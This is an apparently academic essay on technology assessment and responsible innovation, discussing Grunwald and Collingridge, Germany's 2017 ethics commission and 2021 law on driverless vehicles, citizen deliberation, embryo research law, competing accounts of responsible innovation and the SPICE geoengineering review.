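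So the distinction between early and late is more than the "theoretically constructed artifact" Grunwald calls it. He is right that there is time between the two, but for some products it may be too short to use. Real-time assessment could help by reducing *a*, because the assessors already know the field when a problem appears. Parliamentary offices are less well placed, since TAB has to wait for the Bundestag to choose its topics. Keeping alternatives available, as Collingridge advises, could also help by increasing *e*. Grunwald recommends that assessors pay attention to the pace of innovation, but his stages include no method for slowing it.

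### The ethics commission of 2017

Automated driving is a good test because German assessors and politicians began work on it in Grunwald's middle stage. By 2016 the vehicles' purpose was clear and prototypes were on the road, but nobody could yet buy a car that drove itself everywhere. That July the German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which presented its report in June 2017. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a consumer federation and a motorists' club.

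Grunwald was a member of the commission and led one of its five working groups, on the interaction between people and machines. Several of the 20 rules deal with that subject. They require that it always be clear whether the driver or the system is in control, and that the vehicle keep a record of this. Engineers must design the system so that it almost never has to hand control back abruptly, and so that it can reach a safe condition in an emergency without human help. Another member, the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, led the group on unavoidable accidents. The commission issued the rules jointly, so it would be wrong to credit Grunwald with particular ones, especially the famous ones about whom a car may hit.

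The commission concentrated on vehicles that need no driver, either under defined conditions such as certain roads and speeds (Level 4) or everywhere (Level 5). It accepted them only if they promised to cause less harm than human drivers. Its other main rules cover responsibility and freedom:

- Accountability shifts from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators, and to the authorities responsible for roads, policy and law.
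- Manufacturers must keep observing vehicles they have already delivered and improve them where this is reasonable.
- Owners and users decide whether others may use their vehicle's data.
- A legal obligation to use fully automated vehicles is ethically questionable, even if they are safer.

#### Accidents that nobody can avoid

The commission wanted engineers to prevent dilemmas through defensive driving, better brakes or limits on where the vehicles operate. If an accident is unavoidable, the system must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. The commission knew that this rule could backfire, for example if a car hit a road tanker to spare a pedestrian and caused an oil spill that injured others. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

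Choices between human lives were harder. The commission prohibited any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another and sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk. Yet it said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which at first looks like a form of offsetting.

According to the report, programming differs from a decision in the moment because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. If the program reduces the risk to every road user equally, each of them has reason to accept it in advance, as people have reason to accept a vaccine that very rarely harms someone. An invented example shows why the reduction must be equal. Suppose pedestrians and car passengers are equally large groups, and each person's yearly risk of death is 4 in 100,000. A program that reduces everyone's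 risk to 3 gives them all a reason to agree. A program that reduces passengers' risk to 1 but raises pedestrians' to 5 produces the same average risk, but it gives pedestrians no such reason.

This argument justifies less than it seems to, because real programs will rarely help everybody equally. The commission did not conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It also could not agree on cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them to save, so it recommended further study. One expert quoted in the Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* described many of the other rules as rather abstract aims that would take a lot of work to achieve.

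#### From rules to law

Luetge, another member of the commission, writes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that ethics codes for automated cars had rarely, if ever, preceded regulation. The German parliament had already changed its road traffic law to allow systems that take over from a driver for part of a journey. But it had not yet dealt with driverless vehicles, so the commission was early enough to influence those rules.

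The commission influenced German policy. In August 2017 the federal government sent parliament an action plan that promised a binding legal framework based on the commission's principles for unavoidable accidents (Bundesregierung 2017). In 2021 the Bundestag passed a law on driverless vehicles that requires a vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law does not settle whether the number of lives counts, a question on which the commission had failed to agree.

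A group that included an assessor, ethicists and engineers worked on automated driving before it was in general use, and its conclusions became legal requirements within four years. This is better evidence for Grunwald's reply than the mere existence of assessments. However, the prohibition on distinguishing by personal characteristics follows closely from the German constitution's protection of human dignity, so lawmakers might have adopted it without a commission. The prohibition also applies to a very rare kind of accident.

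The more important condition, that the vehicles cause less harm than human drivers, was much harder to check in 2017. A year earlier, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND had calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it caused fewer deaths per mile. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the fleet were just as dangerous, its chance of covering *n* hundred million miles without a death would be *e*^(−1.09*n*), which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. The fleet would therefore have to drive that far without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower.

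No test track can provide such a distance. Regulators can use injuries and minor crashes, which give results sooner because they are more frequent, but most of the evidence still has to come from public roads. The commission asked how much safer the vehicles had to be and which methods would give reliable confidence, but left both questions open. In the middle stage, then, people can learn what they need to know only by deploying the technology to some extent. Small fleets and close monitoring, much as Collingridge advised, are a sensible way to do this.

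### A shortage of goals

The commission dealt mainly with how an automated vehicle should behave. None of its rules concerns how much traffic there should be or what should happen to buses and trains. *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles* (Schippl 2024) takes up these questions. Schippl, who works at Grunwald's institute, ITAS, uses Grunwald's five kinds of knowledge to identify what German policymakers lack. He concludes that the main gaps are in normative knowledge, about what kind of transport Germany wants and why, and hermeneutic knowledge, about what cars mean to people, rather than in forecasts.

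Schippl accepts that nobody can predict how automated vehicles will develop, but he thinks researchers understand the main possibilities well enough. In many traffic models, people travel more once cars drive themselves. The effect on the environment depends largely on whether people use the vehicles individually or collectively. If private automated cars are comfortable enough to draw passengers away from buses, operators will cut services and lose more passengers. Fewer people may need a car if driverless shuttles make public transport cheaper and more frequent, especially in the countryside.

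He compares automated driving with two other technologies. Electric cars have a narrow range of uses, and most German politicians want more of them, so the government mainly needs to know how to speed up their adoption. The possible uses of blockchain in transport are so varied that nobody can draw sensible limits around them. Automated vehicles fall in between, with a limited range of plausible futures and no agreement about which one is desirable.

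His evidence for this disagreement comes from German transport policy. Almost everyone supports "sustainable mobility" in general, but people have argued for decades about speed limits on motorways, parking spaces and car-free streets. Germany's climate law required the transport sector to reduce its emissions by 48% between 1990 and 2030, and the government wanted 15 million electric cars by then. Both aims can be met, at least in theory, without anyone driving less. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found in 2018 that German transport had no overall strategy. Under the federal infrastructure plan, the government forecasts demand and then provides the roads for it, which resembles the hedging circle that Collingridge found in energy planning.

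Schippl relies on studies of culture to explain what cars mean to people. One examined two German states with a large car industry and found that their image of themselves as "automotive states" held back other kinds of transport. Another looked at entertainment programmes on German television, including a popular crime series, and found that car-centred stories dominated. Such studies help explain why an apparently technical proposal about parking can cause so much anger, although they cannot show how much a television series affects transport policy.

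The 2021 law illustrates his point. It requires a technical supervisor who can intervene remotely and allows one person to supervise several vehicles, which suits bus companies and other fleet operators. But parliament did not tie the law to any target for public transport, and carmakers continued to automate private cars.

Schippl argues convincingly that Germany could not decide what to do from better forecasts alone. His description of what is missing as "knowledge" is more doubtful. A commuter who wants a private automated car and a neighbour who wants fewer cars may both know what they want and why. Research can clarify their reasons, but settling their disagreement takes a political decision, and one of them may lose. Schippl partly allows for this, since he wants both more studies and public processes to develop shared goals.

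His claim also depends on the forecasts he treats as less important. He prefers collective use because traffic models suggest that it does less damage. Those models mostly start from vehicles already on the market and calculate the effects on traffic. Schippl acknowledges that researchers know less about how one form of use would come to dominate, and about effects outside transport, such as changes in daily routines. Several of the car's effects that nobody foresaw in 1908 were also outside transport.

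Grunwald also does not really escape the dilemma. He wants Germany to agree on goals soon because later it may be too late to act on them, which is Collingridge's second problem. He adds that a country with enough information can still waste the period when change is easy because it has not decided what to change.

### Driverless cars on the road

When Schippl wrote, driverless services were small and mostly American. By the end of 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was providing several hundred thousand paid driverless rides a week in American cities. Its cars had covered more than 100 million miles, and in the company's own comparison they had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the same places. The German commission had asked for this kind of evidence, which came from public roads in the United States.

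American experience also shows that authorities can still act at this stage. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a Waymo competitor owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding the service about a year later. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. A company can quickly send a correction to its whole fleet, so by Collingridge's standards the control cost of such a mistake is low. It would be much higher if a city had closed its bus routes because passengers had moved to driverless taxis, since a software update could not restore the routes.

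Germany passed its law in 2021, well before it had comparable services. At the start of 2026, Volkswagen's automated minibuses in Hamburg still had safety drivers on board. The 2021 act remains the basis for driverless operation, and since December 2025 a separate regulation has allowed people to steer cars remotely for a five-year trial period. A time limit makes a rule easier to correct, because the government has to justify keeping it. German regulation of the vehicles themselves has therefore come neither too early nor too late, which supports Grunwald's reply.

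The goals that Schippl found missing are still largely missing. In December 2024 the federal government adopted a strategy for autonomous driving that gives public transport an important place and sets dates for bringing vehicles into regular service, but these dates do not determine how many private cars there should be. Parliament had also weakened the climate law that summer, so the transport ministry no longer has to present an emergency programme when its sector misses a yearly target.

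The American services raise another difficulty for Grunwald's account, which counts driverless taxis as collective transport, like shuttles and buses, because passengers do not own them. A taxi that carries one person and then drives empty to the next can add more traffic than a private car making the same trip. A German city that wanted less traffic would have to decide about shared rides and empty journeys as well as ownership, preferably while its driverless fleet was still small.

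## Where the values come from, and who may decide

A city that wants less traffic has to justify valuing quieter streets over cheap rides home, which no traffic model can do. In Germany in the 1990s, philosophers and technology assessors argued about who was competent to justify such value judgments, and each side often denied the other's competence.

In *Technology Assessment or Ethics of Technology?*, Grunwald (1999) weighed two charges: that ethicists knew too little about real decisions (their "operational deficit") and that technology assessors had no justified values on which to base their advice (their "normative deficit"). The second charge arose because assessors relied mainly on sociology and economics, which describe what people do and want. He found both sides partly right, and the weight each deserves depends on the case.

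The dispute grew out of an older German argument about Max Weber's principle that scientists should keep value judgements out of their work. Many social scientists considered such judgements merely subjective, while the philosophers thought that people could give better or worse reasons for them.

In his older essay on sociology and ethics, Grunwald explains why neither field is enough on its own. Someone who decides from facts alone what direction a technology should take commits what he calls a descriptivist fallacy. The opposite, "normativist" fallacy is to rely on principles alone. A philosopher would commit it by declaring that every care-home resident has a right to human company at night, without asking who could work the shifts.

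Schermer, Korthals and Swierstra found much the same two faults in applied ethics and STS. They accused applied ethicists of "technology blindness" and the most influential STS scholars of a "normative deficit", sometimes combined with hostility to ethics. So when Grunwald proposed in 2011 to join ethics to STS as well, he faced a similar dispute again.

### Argument, surveys and deliberation

Suppose a town has to decide whether its care homes may use talking robots to keep residents with dementia company at night. TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, faced a similar question in its study of care robots. The town could look for an answer through moral argument, a survey, or deliberation among the people affected.

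An ethicist would begin with a principle, such as that carers must not deceive the people in their care, and ask whether people with different customs could also accept it. But thoughtful people start from different principles, and nobody has authorised the ethicist to choose among them. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann worried that moral argument can also harden a conflict, because it puts people's respect for one another at stake. Grunwald concedes that the German disputes over nuclear waste transports and genetic engineering make this plausible.

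Grunwald replies that disagreement is the reason for having ethics. This gives ethicists work to do but doesn't show that they can settle the disagreement, and he does not claim that they can resolve every conflict.

A survey seems more democratic. In the 1990s, social scientists offered to find out which values the public widely shared, so that engineers and politicians could bring technology into line with them. The ethicists objected that this was a step from "is" to "ought". In the case of the robots, the reasoning would be:

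1. Seventy per cent of the townspeople approve of the robots.
2. Therefore, the care homes ought to use them.

The conclusion follows only with the added premise that the town ought to do whatever most of its people approve of. That premise is a moral claim, and the survey provides no evidence for it. It is reasonable for choosing the colour of the town's buses, but much less so here, because the 70% may be healthy adults who will never spend a night with the robot. Grunwald distinguishes acceptance, which researchers can measure, from acceptability, which somebody has to justify.

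Surveys also have a practical weakness. Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, points out that people often answer questions about a new technology without having thought about it. The results may represent the population accurately and still include opinions that a little information would change. Grunwald accepts that politicians do need such figures to know how the public will receive a programme.

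Deliberation is meant to avoid both problems. Its supporters argue that only a fair process, in which those affected have equal access to information, can produce legitimate criteria. This idea comes from discourse ethics, which holds that a rule is valid if everyone affected could agree to it in free and fair discussion.

There is good evidence that ordinary citizens can deliberate about technology. Hennen cites several studies in which lay people understood expert knowledge and used it to support their own moral views. He also cites a study by John Dryzek and colleagues of seven citizens' juries and conferences on genetically modified food. In every case the citizens reached conclusions that the interested parties had not expected. The citizens asked for precaution and strict regulation, while scientists and industry wanted to open the way for innovation. These results make it hard to see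 the panels as mere tools of the technology's supporters.

Critics still doubt that such panels can speak for anyone else. If the town draws 15 residents by lot, a group that makes up 5% of the population has a 46% chance (0.95<sup>15</sup>) of having nobody on the panel. The organisers choose the topic, the experts and the moderator, and Andrew Stirling has argued that powerful interests can use any of these choices to get the result they want. Hennen replies that manipulation does not discredit the rules of good participation, just as fraud does not make the rules of science worthless. He thinks much depends on whether an independent institution runs the process or a ministry hires a contractor.

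His reply is convincing about manipulation but less so about representation. In one Austrian case, a panel concluded that it could not speak for the general public because its members now knew much more than other people. Hennen takes this as proof that they had understood their role. But it also means that a panel becomes less like the public as its members learn about the issue, which they are there to do. The council can learn from the panel's report what informed citizens might think, but the other townspeople have not agreed to it.

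Some of the people affected cannot deliberate. Residents with advanced dementia and future generations would need somebody to speak for them, and choosing that person again raises the question of who has the authority to decide.

### "If you hold this, then that follows"

Grunwald combines these sources because each is inadequate alone. In Grunwald and Frigo, he describes a division of labour in which social scientists report what people value and ethicists examine the reasons. Participation makes the resulting criteria legitimate, and assessors disclose how they reached their conclusions. The decision stays with whoever has the authority to make it.

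Ethicists can work within this arrangement because their advice is conditional. For the care homes, it might take two forms:

- If carers must never deceive residents, and if many residents would take the robot for a person, then the homes should not use it in its present form.
- If relief from distress matters most, and if the robot calms residents better than anything else the town can afford, then the homes may use it.

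Each conclusion follows from its own premises. Assessors can investigate the factual premises by running a trial, and ethicists can ask whether the first principle would also rule out the soft toys that some homes already give to residents. The choice between the principles belongs to the town. Grunwald describes assessors as experts in "if/then-chains" who have no mandate to make the "if" binding.

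This is why disclosure matters so much to Grunwald. A councillor who dislikes a conclusion can see which premise to dispute, and scientists, interest groups and citizens can each check the parts they know about. In *The normative basis of (health) technology assessment* (2004), he adds that ethicists can weigh the arguments as well as reveal their structure. Otherwise, he fears, the parties will simply bargain and the more powerful will win.

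The method is better at revealing the premises an assessor used than the ones they left out. Dozens of principles might apply to the robots, and a report has room for only a few. If the assessor works out the consequences of honesty and comfort but never mentions the wages of night staff, the report may state every premise openly, but the selection will still favour one side. Participation helps because a night carer on the panel would probably raise the issue of wages.

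#### The values that are not conditional

Grunwald does not let clients choose every premise. He adopts the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's distinction between cognitive rationality (whether beliefs are sound), practical rationality (whether the means suit the end) and evaluative rationality (whether the end itself is justifiable).

Grunwald's example is a dictator who commissions a study of surveillance technology and wants to be sure that opponents cannot hack it. The researchers might get their facts right and recommend the most effective system, but the study would fail the third test. Grunwald thinks assessors around the world would refuse to call it technology assessment. He counts democracy, human rights and sustainable development among the field's foundations, although people who agree on these values in general often disagree about what the values require in a particular case.

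Grunwald (2019), in *The inherently democratic nature of technology assessment*, bases the commitment to democracy on John Dewey and Jürgen Habermas. Dewey sees democracy as the way people regulate the indirect consequences of one another's actions, and he considers everyone capable of helping to decide. The side effects of technology are such indirect consequences.

Habermas argued, as Hennen explains, that experts and politicians should test each other's claims in front of an informed public. Politicians may then learn that a goal is unaffordable, and experts may learn that a technically excellent solution is unacceptable. This "pragmatist" model was his alternative to two common ones. In the "decisionistic" model, politicians choose the goals according to their interests and scientists supply the means. In the "technocratic" model, experts treat every political question as a technical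 problem with a correct solution. Habermas thought that the conditions for his own model were largely missing, above all the informed public.

Conditional advice can fit with an unconditional commitment to democracy, because advice that depends on people's values makes sense only when they are free to state those values. But this position offers nothing to someone who rejects democracy, and Grunwald accepts that deliberation always needs some prior agreement among the participants. Lekka-Kowalik (2018), in *Rational Technology Assessment in Need of a Philosophical Framework*, wants to make his programme more radical. She argues that assessors need a fuller philosophical basis than he gives them if they are to issue value judgements and recommendations. A fuller basis would make their conclusions firmer, but only for people who accepted it.

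### The adviser who does not recommend

Brian Wynne, a British STS scholar, accused technology assessment of being technocratic in his 1975 article *The rhetoric of consensus politics*. According to Grunwald and Frigo, STS scholars have repeated the charge ever since, partly because they and technology assessors work in different settings. An assessment office is part of the political system it advises, which gives it access to decisions but makes it hard for the office to criticise the system's basic convictions.

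Grunwald argues that the assessor should be an "honest broker", a term from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An honest broker offers decision-makers a range of options, whereas an "issue advocate" argues for one of them. TAB works as an honest broker and makes no recommendations.

The office's rules are also meant to keep it from serving one party. According to EPTA, the research committee has a standing group of rapporteurs, one from each party, who prepare every decision about TAB's work. EPTA says they propose topics to the committee unanimously, and a third of the committee's members can then accept a proposal. The committee also approves the final reports. Grunwald says the need for consensus ensures that TAB's reports are neither socialist nor conservative.

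The consensus rule protects well against the bias of any one party, but not against assumptions that all the parties share, which would worry a critic of technocracy most. In Grunwald's own example, if every party in the Bundestag wants economic growth, a report that takes growth for granted will pass without comment. He admits that assessors who fear for their funding may censor themselves and end up favouring the existing system. He thinks the field has learned to manage this danger, and mentions quality checks and the basic funding that gives his institute in Karlsruhe some freedom to choose its own topics. That freedom is probably a better answer to Wynne than the consensus rule, since researchers there can take up a question that no party has asked.

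#### Can a broker be neutral?

The political scientist Pierre Delvenne thinks neutrality is a myth. In a 2019 debate with Grunwald, which Nierling and Torgersen moderated, he argued that assessors favour certain futures whenever they choose a theme or frame a question. Assessors who study how to reach a carbon-free society, for example, assume that society should become carbon-free.

Grunwald answered that assessors must take sides when democracy itself is under attack, but should not favour a particular technology or interest. He then conceded that if an inclusive and careful assessment clearly favours one technology, the assessors should say so in public, which considerably changes the meaning of "honest broker". His general theory therefore does not require TAB's rule against recommendations, which is a rule for one parliamentary office.

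Grunwald is right that a conclusion reached through a fair hearing differs from a lobbyist's, just as a judge who finds for the plaintiff after such a hearing has not been partisan. But a judge hears cases brought by other people under laws written by other people, while assessors often help to define the question, so Delvenne has the better argument on this point. It seems more accurate to call a good assessor impartial between the parties to a dispute than to call the assessment neutral.

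#### The blackout study

Grunwald's main example of such an adviser's influence is TAB's study of a long power cut, *What happens during a blackout* (2011), which he says had an effect before it was published.

If so, the findings cannot have been the cause. The topic may have gained importance because parliament had taken it up. Or doing the research may have had an effect, since a waterworks manager asked by a researcher how long the emergency generator would last may go and check the fuel. Either explanation supports Grunwald's claim that raising a question can be a form of influence. But since parliament chooses TAB's topics, politicians would deserve much of the credit for this kind of influence.

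The blackout is also an easy case for an impartial adviser, because nobody wants a blackout. People would begin to disagree over the remedies, for example over whether electricity customers or taxpayers should pay for more generators.

Better evidence is hard to find because, as EPTA notes, bills never name the sources that inspired them and assessors are one voice among many. TAB therefore has to rely on indirect signs, above all whether members of parliament are satisfied. But a satisfied member may have learned something and still voted the way they would have without the advice. Hennen adds that independent advice usually makes a decision more complicated, which politicians under pressure seldom want.

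He also reports on a comparison of 16 participatory assessments in Europe. The assessments attracted more political attention when the parties had not yet taken firm positions and when the organiser had a recognised advisory role, as the Danish Board of Technology did. They had little chance of attracting it when the debate was far advanced and a decision was close. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies to advice as well, because politicians are most willing to listen while the options are still open, when advisers know least.

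### Values built into a product

Engineers often have to settle questions of value long before a parliament considers them. Value sensitive design gives them a method for turning moral values into product requirements. A team designing the night-time robot might start with privacy, work out what it means for a person who needs supervision, and ask residents, relatives and carers about it. The team could then turn the answers into specifications, such as processing speech on the device and storing no recordings.

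The method directly addresses the operational deficit by giving ethical reflection a definite place in practice. It still needs the three sources of values, because somebody has to decide which values go on the list, and what to do if relatives want recordings for safety while residents want none. If the manufacturer decides alone, a private company settles a question that the town might have wanted to discuss.

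Grunwald supports designing with values in mind and thinks engineers need some ethical education, but he objects that good design cannot determine how a product is later used. A care home could buy the private, well-mannered robot and then dismiss half of its night staff. The robot would still meet its specifications, but the residents would have less human company than before.

Grunwald supports this with Hans Jonas's observation that the greatest ethical problems come from technologies that work as intended. Combustion engines contribute to climate change by running normally. In Grunwald's view, social media have damaged public debate because they provide fast, anonymous communication so well. A designer who looks only for malfunctions and misuse will miss this kind of harm.

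Value sensitive design is still useful despite the objection. A robot that stores no recordings cannot leak them, whatever the care home does with its staff. Design works well for harms that depend on the device, but much less well for harms that depend on what other people do once they have it. Staffing rules would have to deal with those harms, and somebody would have to monitor the homes to find out whether the rules were necessary.

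### When people still disagree

Research on human embryos is a severe test for Grunwald's settlement, because the two sides still disagree after decades of discussion. Since 1991, German law has prohibited destroying embryos for research. Around 2000, scientists wanted to import stem cells that laboratories abroad had already obtained from embryos, and the Bundestag had to decide whether to allow it.

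Ethicists could give clear conditional advice. If an embryo has the same moral status as a born child, then no medical benefit justifies destroying it. If its status grows as it develops, then an important enough medical purpose may justify research at a very early stage. Ethicists could also test each side's position for consistency, for instance by asking opponents of the research what should happen to embryos left over from fertility treatment. But neither kind of advice settles which view of the embryo's moral status the Bundestag should accept.

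Participation would not settle the matter either. A citizens' panel might clear up misunderstandings about the science and still disagree, though its members could explain their reasons better. If the panel voted eleven to nine on whether an embryo is a person, the result would give the minority no reason to change its mind.

In 2002 the Bundestag reached a compromise that let researchers import stem cells for important purposes, but only from lines that existed before January 1 of that year. The cutoff was meant to keep German demand from encouraging anyone to destroy more embryos. In 2008 the Bundestag moved it to May 2007 because scientists wanted newer lines.

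Neither principle leads to this law, which came from political negotiation. Conditional advice could still show what the compromise depended on. If the date is meant to remove an incentive, people must believe that parliament will not keep moving it. An assessor could have pointed this out in 2008 without taking a position on the status of embryos.

Grunwald's requirement that values be generalisable causes more difficulty. He says assessors should draw on religious moral positions only where these meet the standards of secular philosophy, and he mentions the dispute over embryos as a hard case. A Catholic who believes life is sacred from conception may object that applying this standard settles the question before the debate begins. An opponent of embryo research can also offer secular arguments, but then has to leave out what may be their main reason.

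Delvenne would expect this. He and Céline Parotte recommend the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that some conflicts have no rational resolution and that a democracy needs them to stay alive. They trace technology assessment's commitment to rational argument to Habermas and observe that hardly anyone in the field disputes it. In the 2019 debate, Grunwald replied that Habermas's consensus is an ideal to aim at, and he agreed that conflict drives democracy. The remaining difference affects what assessors should do with a divided panel. A follower of Habermas would look for further common ground, while a follower of Mouffe would report the division as the result and make sure that the minority's view reached parliament intact.

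For embryo research, the second course seems better. A moderator who presses for a joint statement may get one so vague that both sides can sign it, and parliament would not see from it how deeply they disagree. Grunwald's demand for transparency also supports the second course.

Grunwald admits that the field has not worked out which procedures can create legitimacy when a conflict cannot be resolved. In practice, the Bundestag voted, and the losing side obeyed the law because it had accepted, long before any technology assessment began, that parliament had the right to decide.

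## What responsible innovation adds, and what its critics say

Parliaments vote on a few questions about new technology, such as the import of stem cells. Researchers, funders and companies settle most of the others, and responsible innovation is largely an attempt to improve those decisions. In 2011, Grunwald listed what he thought it changed. Its practitioners try to shape how a technology enters use, as well as the technology itself. They pay more attention to what society needs, involve more groups, and intervene in projects instead of observing them from a distance. In a Dutch funding programme he mentions, one panel judged applications by their value to society, and other panels followed the funded projects.

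Other writers use the same name for rather different requirements, so an innovation can pass by one account and fail by another.

### Four accounts

René von Schomberg wants innovators and other members of society to respond to one another about whether a product is acceptable, sustainable and desirable. In *Prospects for technology assessment in a framework of responsible research and innovation* (von Schomberg, 2012), he bases these standards on the European Union's treaty, which commits its members to social justice, equality between women and men, environmental protection and a competitive economy. He uses these aims as "normative anchor points" for deciding which effects research should have. A research funder can start from them because the EU's members have agreed to them, whereas people in modern societies disagree about what makes a good life. Profit may be necessary, but a product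 must also be acceptable, meaning that it respects the EU's charter of fundamental rights and its safety rules, and desirable, meaning that it also serves aims such as quality of life.

The treaty gives his account more content than critics who call it empty acknowledge. However, the treaty does not rank its aims, and Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012) point out in *Responsible Research and Innovation* that some of them directly oppose one another. For example, a larger airport serves growth but harms the climate, so both its supporters and its opponents can cite the treaty.

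Von Schomberg also asks what problem a technology is supposed to solve. His example is an imagined device that detects disease before symptoms appear. Its designers probably assume that doctors should identify every disease, even if no treatment exists and the person does not feel ill. The device might also draw attention away from prevention.

In a 2013 article, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described responsible innovation as a way of taking care of the future, and gave it four dimensions:

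- Anticipation means exploring early what a technology might do, including what nobody intends, without trying to predict it.
- Reflexivity means that institutions examine their own assumptions and accept that other people may see the issue differently.
- Inclusion means bringing the public and affected groups into the discussion.
- Responsiveness means changing the direction or pace of the work when people's values or the circumstances require it.

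The article is among the most cited on the subject, according to *Reviewing responsible research and innovation* (Cuppen, van de Grift and Pesch, 2019). In his interview with Frigo, Grunwald says the four dimensions are close to those of technology assessment, which he lists as anticipation, inclusion and the management of complexity, all meant to increase reflexivity. Responsiveness has no clear counterpart in his list. It is probably the most important addition, because an assessor can advise a laboratory to change course, but only the people who run or fund the laboratory can do so.

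The four dimensions of responsible innovation describe a procedure without specifying its purpose. A tobacco company could explore the future of a new cigarette, question its own assumptions, consult smokers and adjust the flavour. Owen and his co-authors would reply that people should ask, before the work begins, why anyone should do it and who will benefit. That is a good answer if the procedure can end with a decision not to make the cigarette.

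Jeroen van den Hoven, a Dutch philosopher, starts from conflicts between obligations. If a person ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both, van den Hoven (2021) infers that they also ought to bring about a situation in which they can. His "moral axiom" of responsible innovation, which follows from this, is that people who can innovate today to meet more of their obligations tomorrow ought to do so. One of his examples is a bus near Delft that was sustainable but unsafe. The operator should not have to choose between sustainability and safety, because an engineer may be able to build a bus that offers both.

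*Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2021 article van den Hoven co-wrote, calls the predicament "moral overload". During the pandemic, governments wanted both to trace infected people and to respect their privacy. Some contact-tracing apps eased the conflict by storing anonymous codes from nearby phones on the user's own phone, so that people could learn of an exposure without the state keeping a list of their contacts. However, health authorities lost data they would have liked for studying the epidemic.

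Van den Hoven gives innovators a positive duty, which the other accounts lack. His axiom is harder to apply when an innovation creates obligations as well as meeting them. A technology that cooled the planet might let a government protect both the climate and its coal miners' jobs. Later governments would then have to keep the cooling going, because temperatures would rise quickly if they stopped. Someone would have to weigh these obligations, rather than count them, to judge whether this is an improvement.

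Grunwald requires constructive technology assessment plus explicit ethical reflection, with attention to the rules, the knowledge and the distribution of responsibility.

| Account | What it requires | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Von Schomberg | Innovators and others respond to one another and aim at acceptable, sustainable and desirable products | EU treaty and charter |
| Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten | Anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness | Deliberation among those involved |
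| Van den Hoven | Innovation that lets people meet obligations that used to conflict | Moral philosophy |
| Grunwald | Constructive assessment plus explicit ethics | Conditional ethical advice, then a democratic decision |

An invented case shows how these accounts differ. Without consulting anyone, a company breeds a blight-resistant potato that lets farmers grow as much as before with far less fungicide. By van den Hoven's account this is a responsible innovation, because farmers can now both feed people and protect the soil. By the four dimensions it is not, because nobody outside the company could have influenced it. Von Schomberg would approve of the product but object to the process. Grunwald would want to know whether the rules on plant breeding covered the case, what biologists knew about the potato's effects, and who had the right to decide. If the company had instead consulted widely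 for years and produced a potato that still needed spraying, defenders of the four dimensions would call it a responsible innovation and van den Hoven would not.

### A daughter or a critic of technology assessment?

Grunwald's formula treats responsible innovation as a continuation of technology assessment. In 2017 Harro van Lente, Tsjalling Swierstra and Pierre-Benoît Joly tried interpreting it as a criticism of technology assessment instead.

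They argue that assessors dealt almost exclusively with "hard" impacts. An impact is hard if people can quantify it, nearly everyone agrees that it is harmful, and a clear chain of causes leads back to somebody who can be held to account. Cancer caused by a leaking chemical plant is one example. A technology's effects on friendship, the pace of life or people's sense of identity are "soft", so officials treat them as private matters. Assessors could discuss conflicts between well-established values, such as health and cost, but tended to avoid cases in which people were unsure what a value meant or whether it was a public matter.

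The claim overstates the history. The Danish citizens' panel on gene therapy asked in 1995 whether the country should allow the treatment at all, and the German parliamentary office asked what good care is in its work on care robots. But Grunwald's own formula supports much of the claim. Defining responsible innovation as constructive assessment plus explicit ethics implies that explicit ethics was missing before, and he said much the same in 1999 when he complained of a "normative deficit".

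The two interpretations differ more in what they imply should be done. In Grunwald's view, an assessment office can close the gap by working with ethicists. Van Lente and his co-authors suspect that the gap arose because the politicians who read the reports could not base a law on soft impacts and so had no use for them. If that is right, adding an ethicist to the team will change the report, but politicians will still have no use for the soft impacts it describes. This is the stronger part of their argument. They also warn that the label "responsible innovation" may mainly help a product to gain acceptance.

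### The balloon that did not fly

A British project tested whether reviewers could act on concerns beyond physical risk. In Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), scientists studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Engineers on the project planned to raise a balloon on a one-kilometre hose in eastern England in October 2011 and spray about 150 litres of water. The water could not have affected the climate. The engineers wanted to see how the hose behaved in the wind, because a working system would need one about 20 kilometres long.

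The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), made the test conditional on a stage-gate review. Companies use such reviews in product development, and release more money only when a project meets set criteria. Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list the members of the SPICE panel: an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a representative of civil society and two social scientists. They asked whether the team had:

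1. identified the risks of the test and made them acceptable,
2. complied with the relevant regulations,
3. communicated the nature and purpose of the project clearly,
4. described possible applications and impacts, with a way to review them,
5. found ways to learn what the public and interested groups thought.

In June 2011 the panel was satisfied on the first two points and asked for more work on the other three. In September EPSRC postponed the test. At about the same time, more than 50 organisations demanded that the funders cancel it. They were led by the ETC Group, which had also protested against self-regulation in synthetic biology. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, called off the test in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for geoengineering and a patent application for similar technology that two people involved had filed before the project began. The laboratory work and computer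 modelling continued.

The review very probably caused part of the delay, since the funder had tied its decision to the panel's advice. Its effect on the cancellation is much less certain. Protest, press coverage and the patent also added to the pressure to cancel, and there was no similar balloon project without a review for comparison. The delay may have given the patent time to become a problem, but a journalist might have found it anyway. Owen and Macnaghten, who helped to run the review, also wrote some of the main accounts of it.

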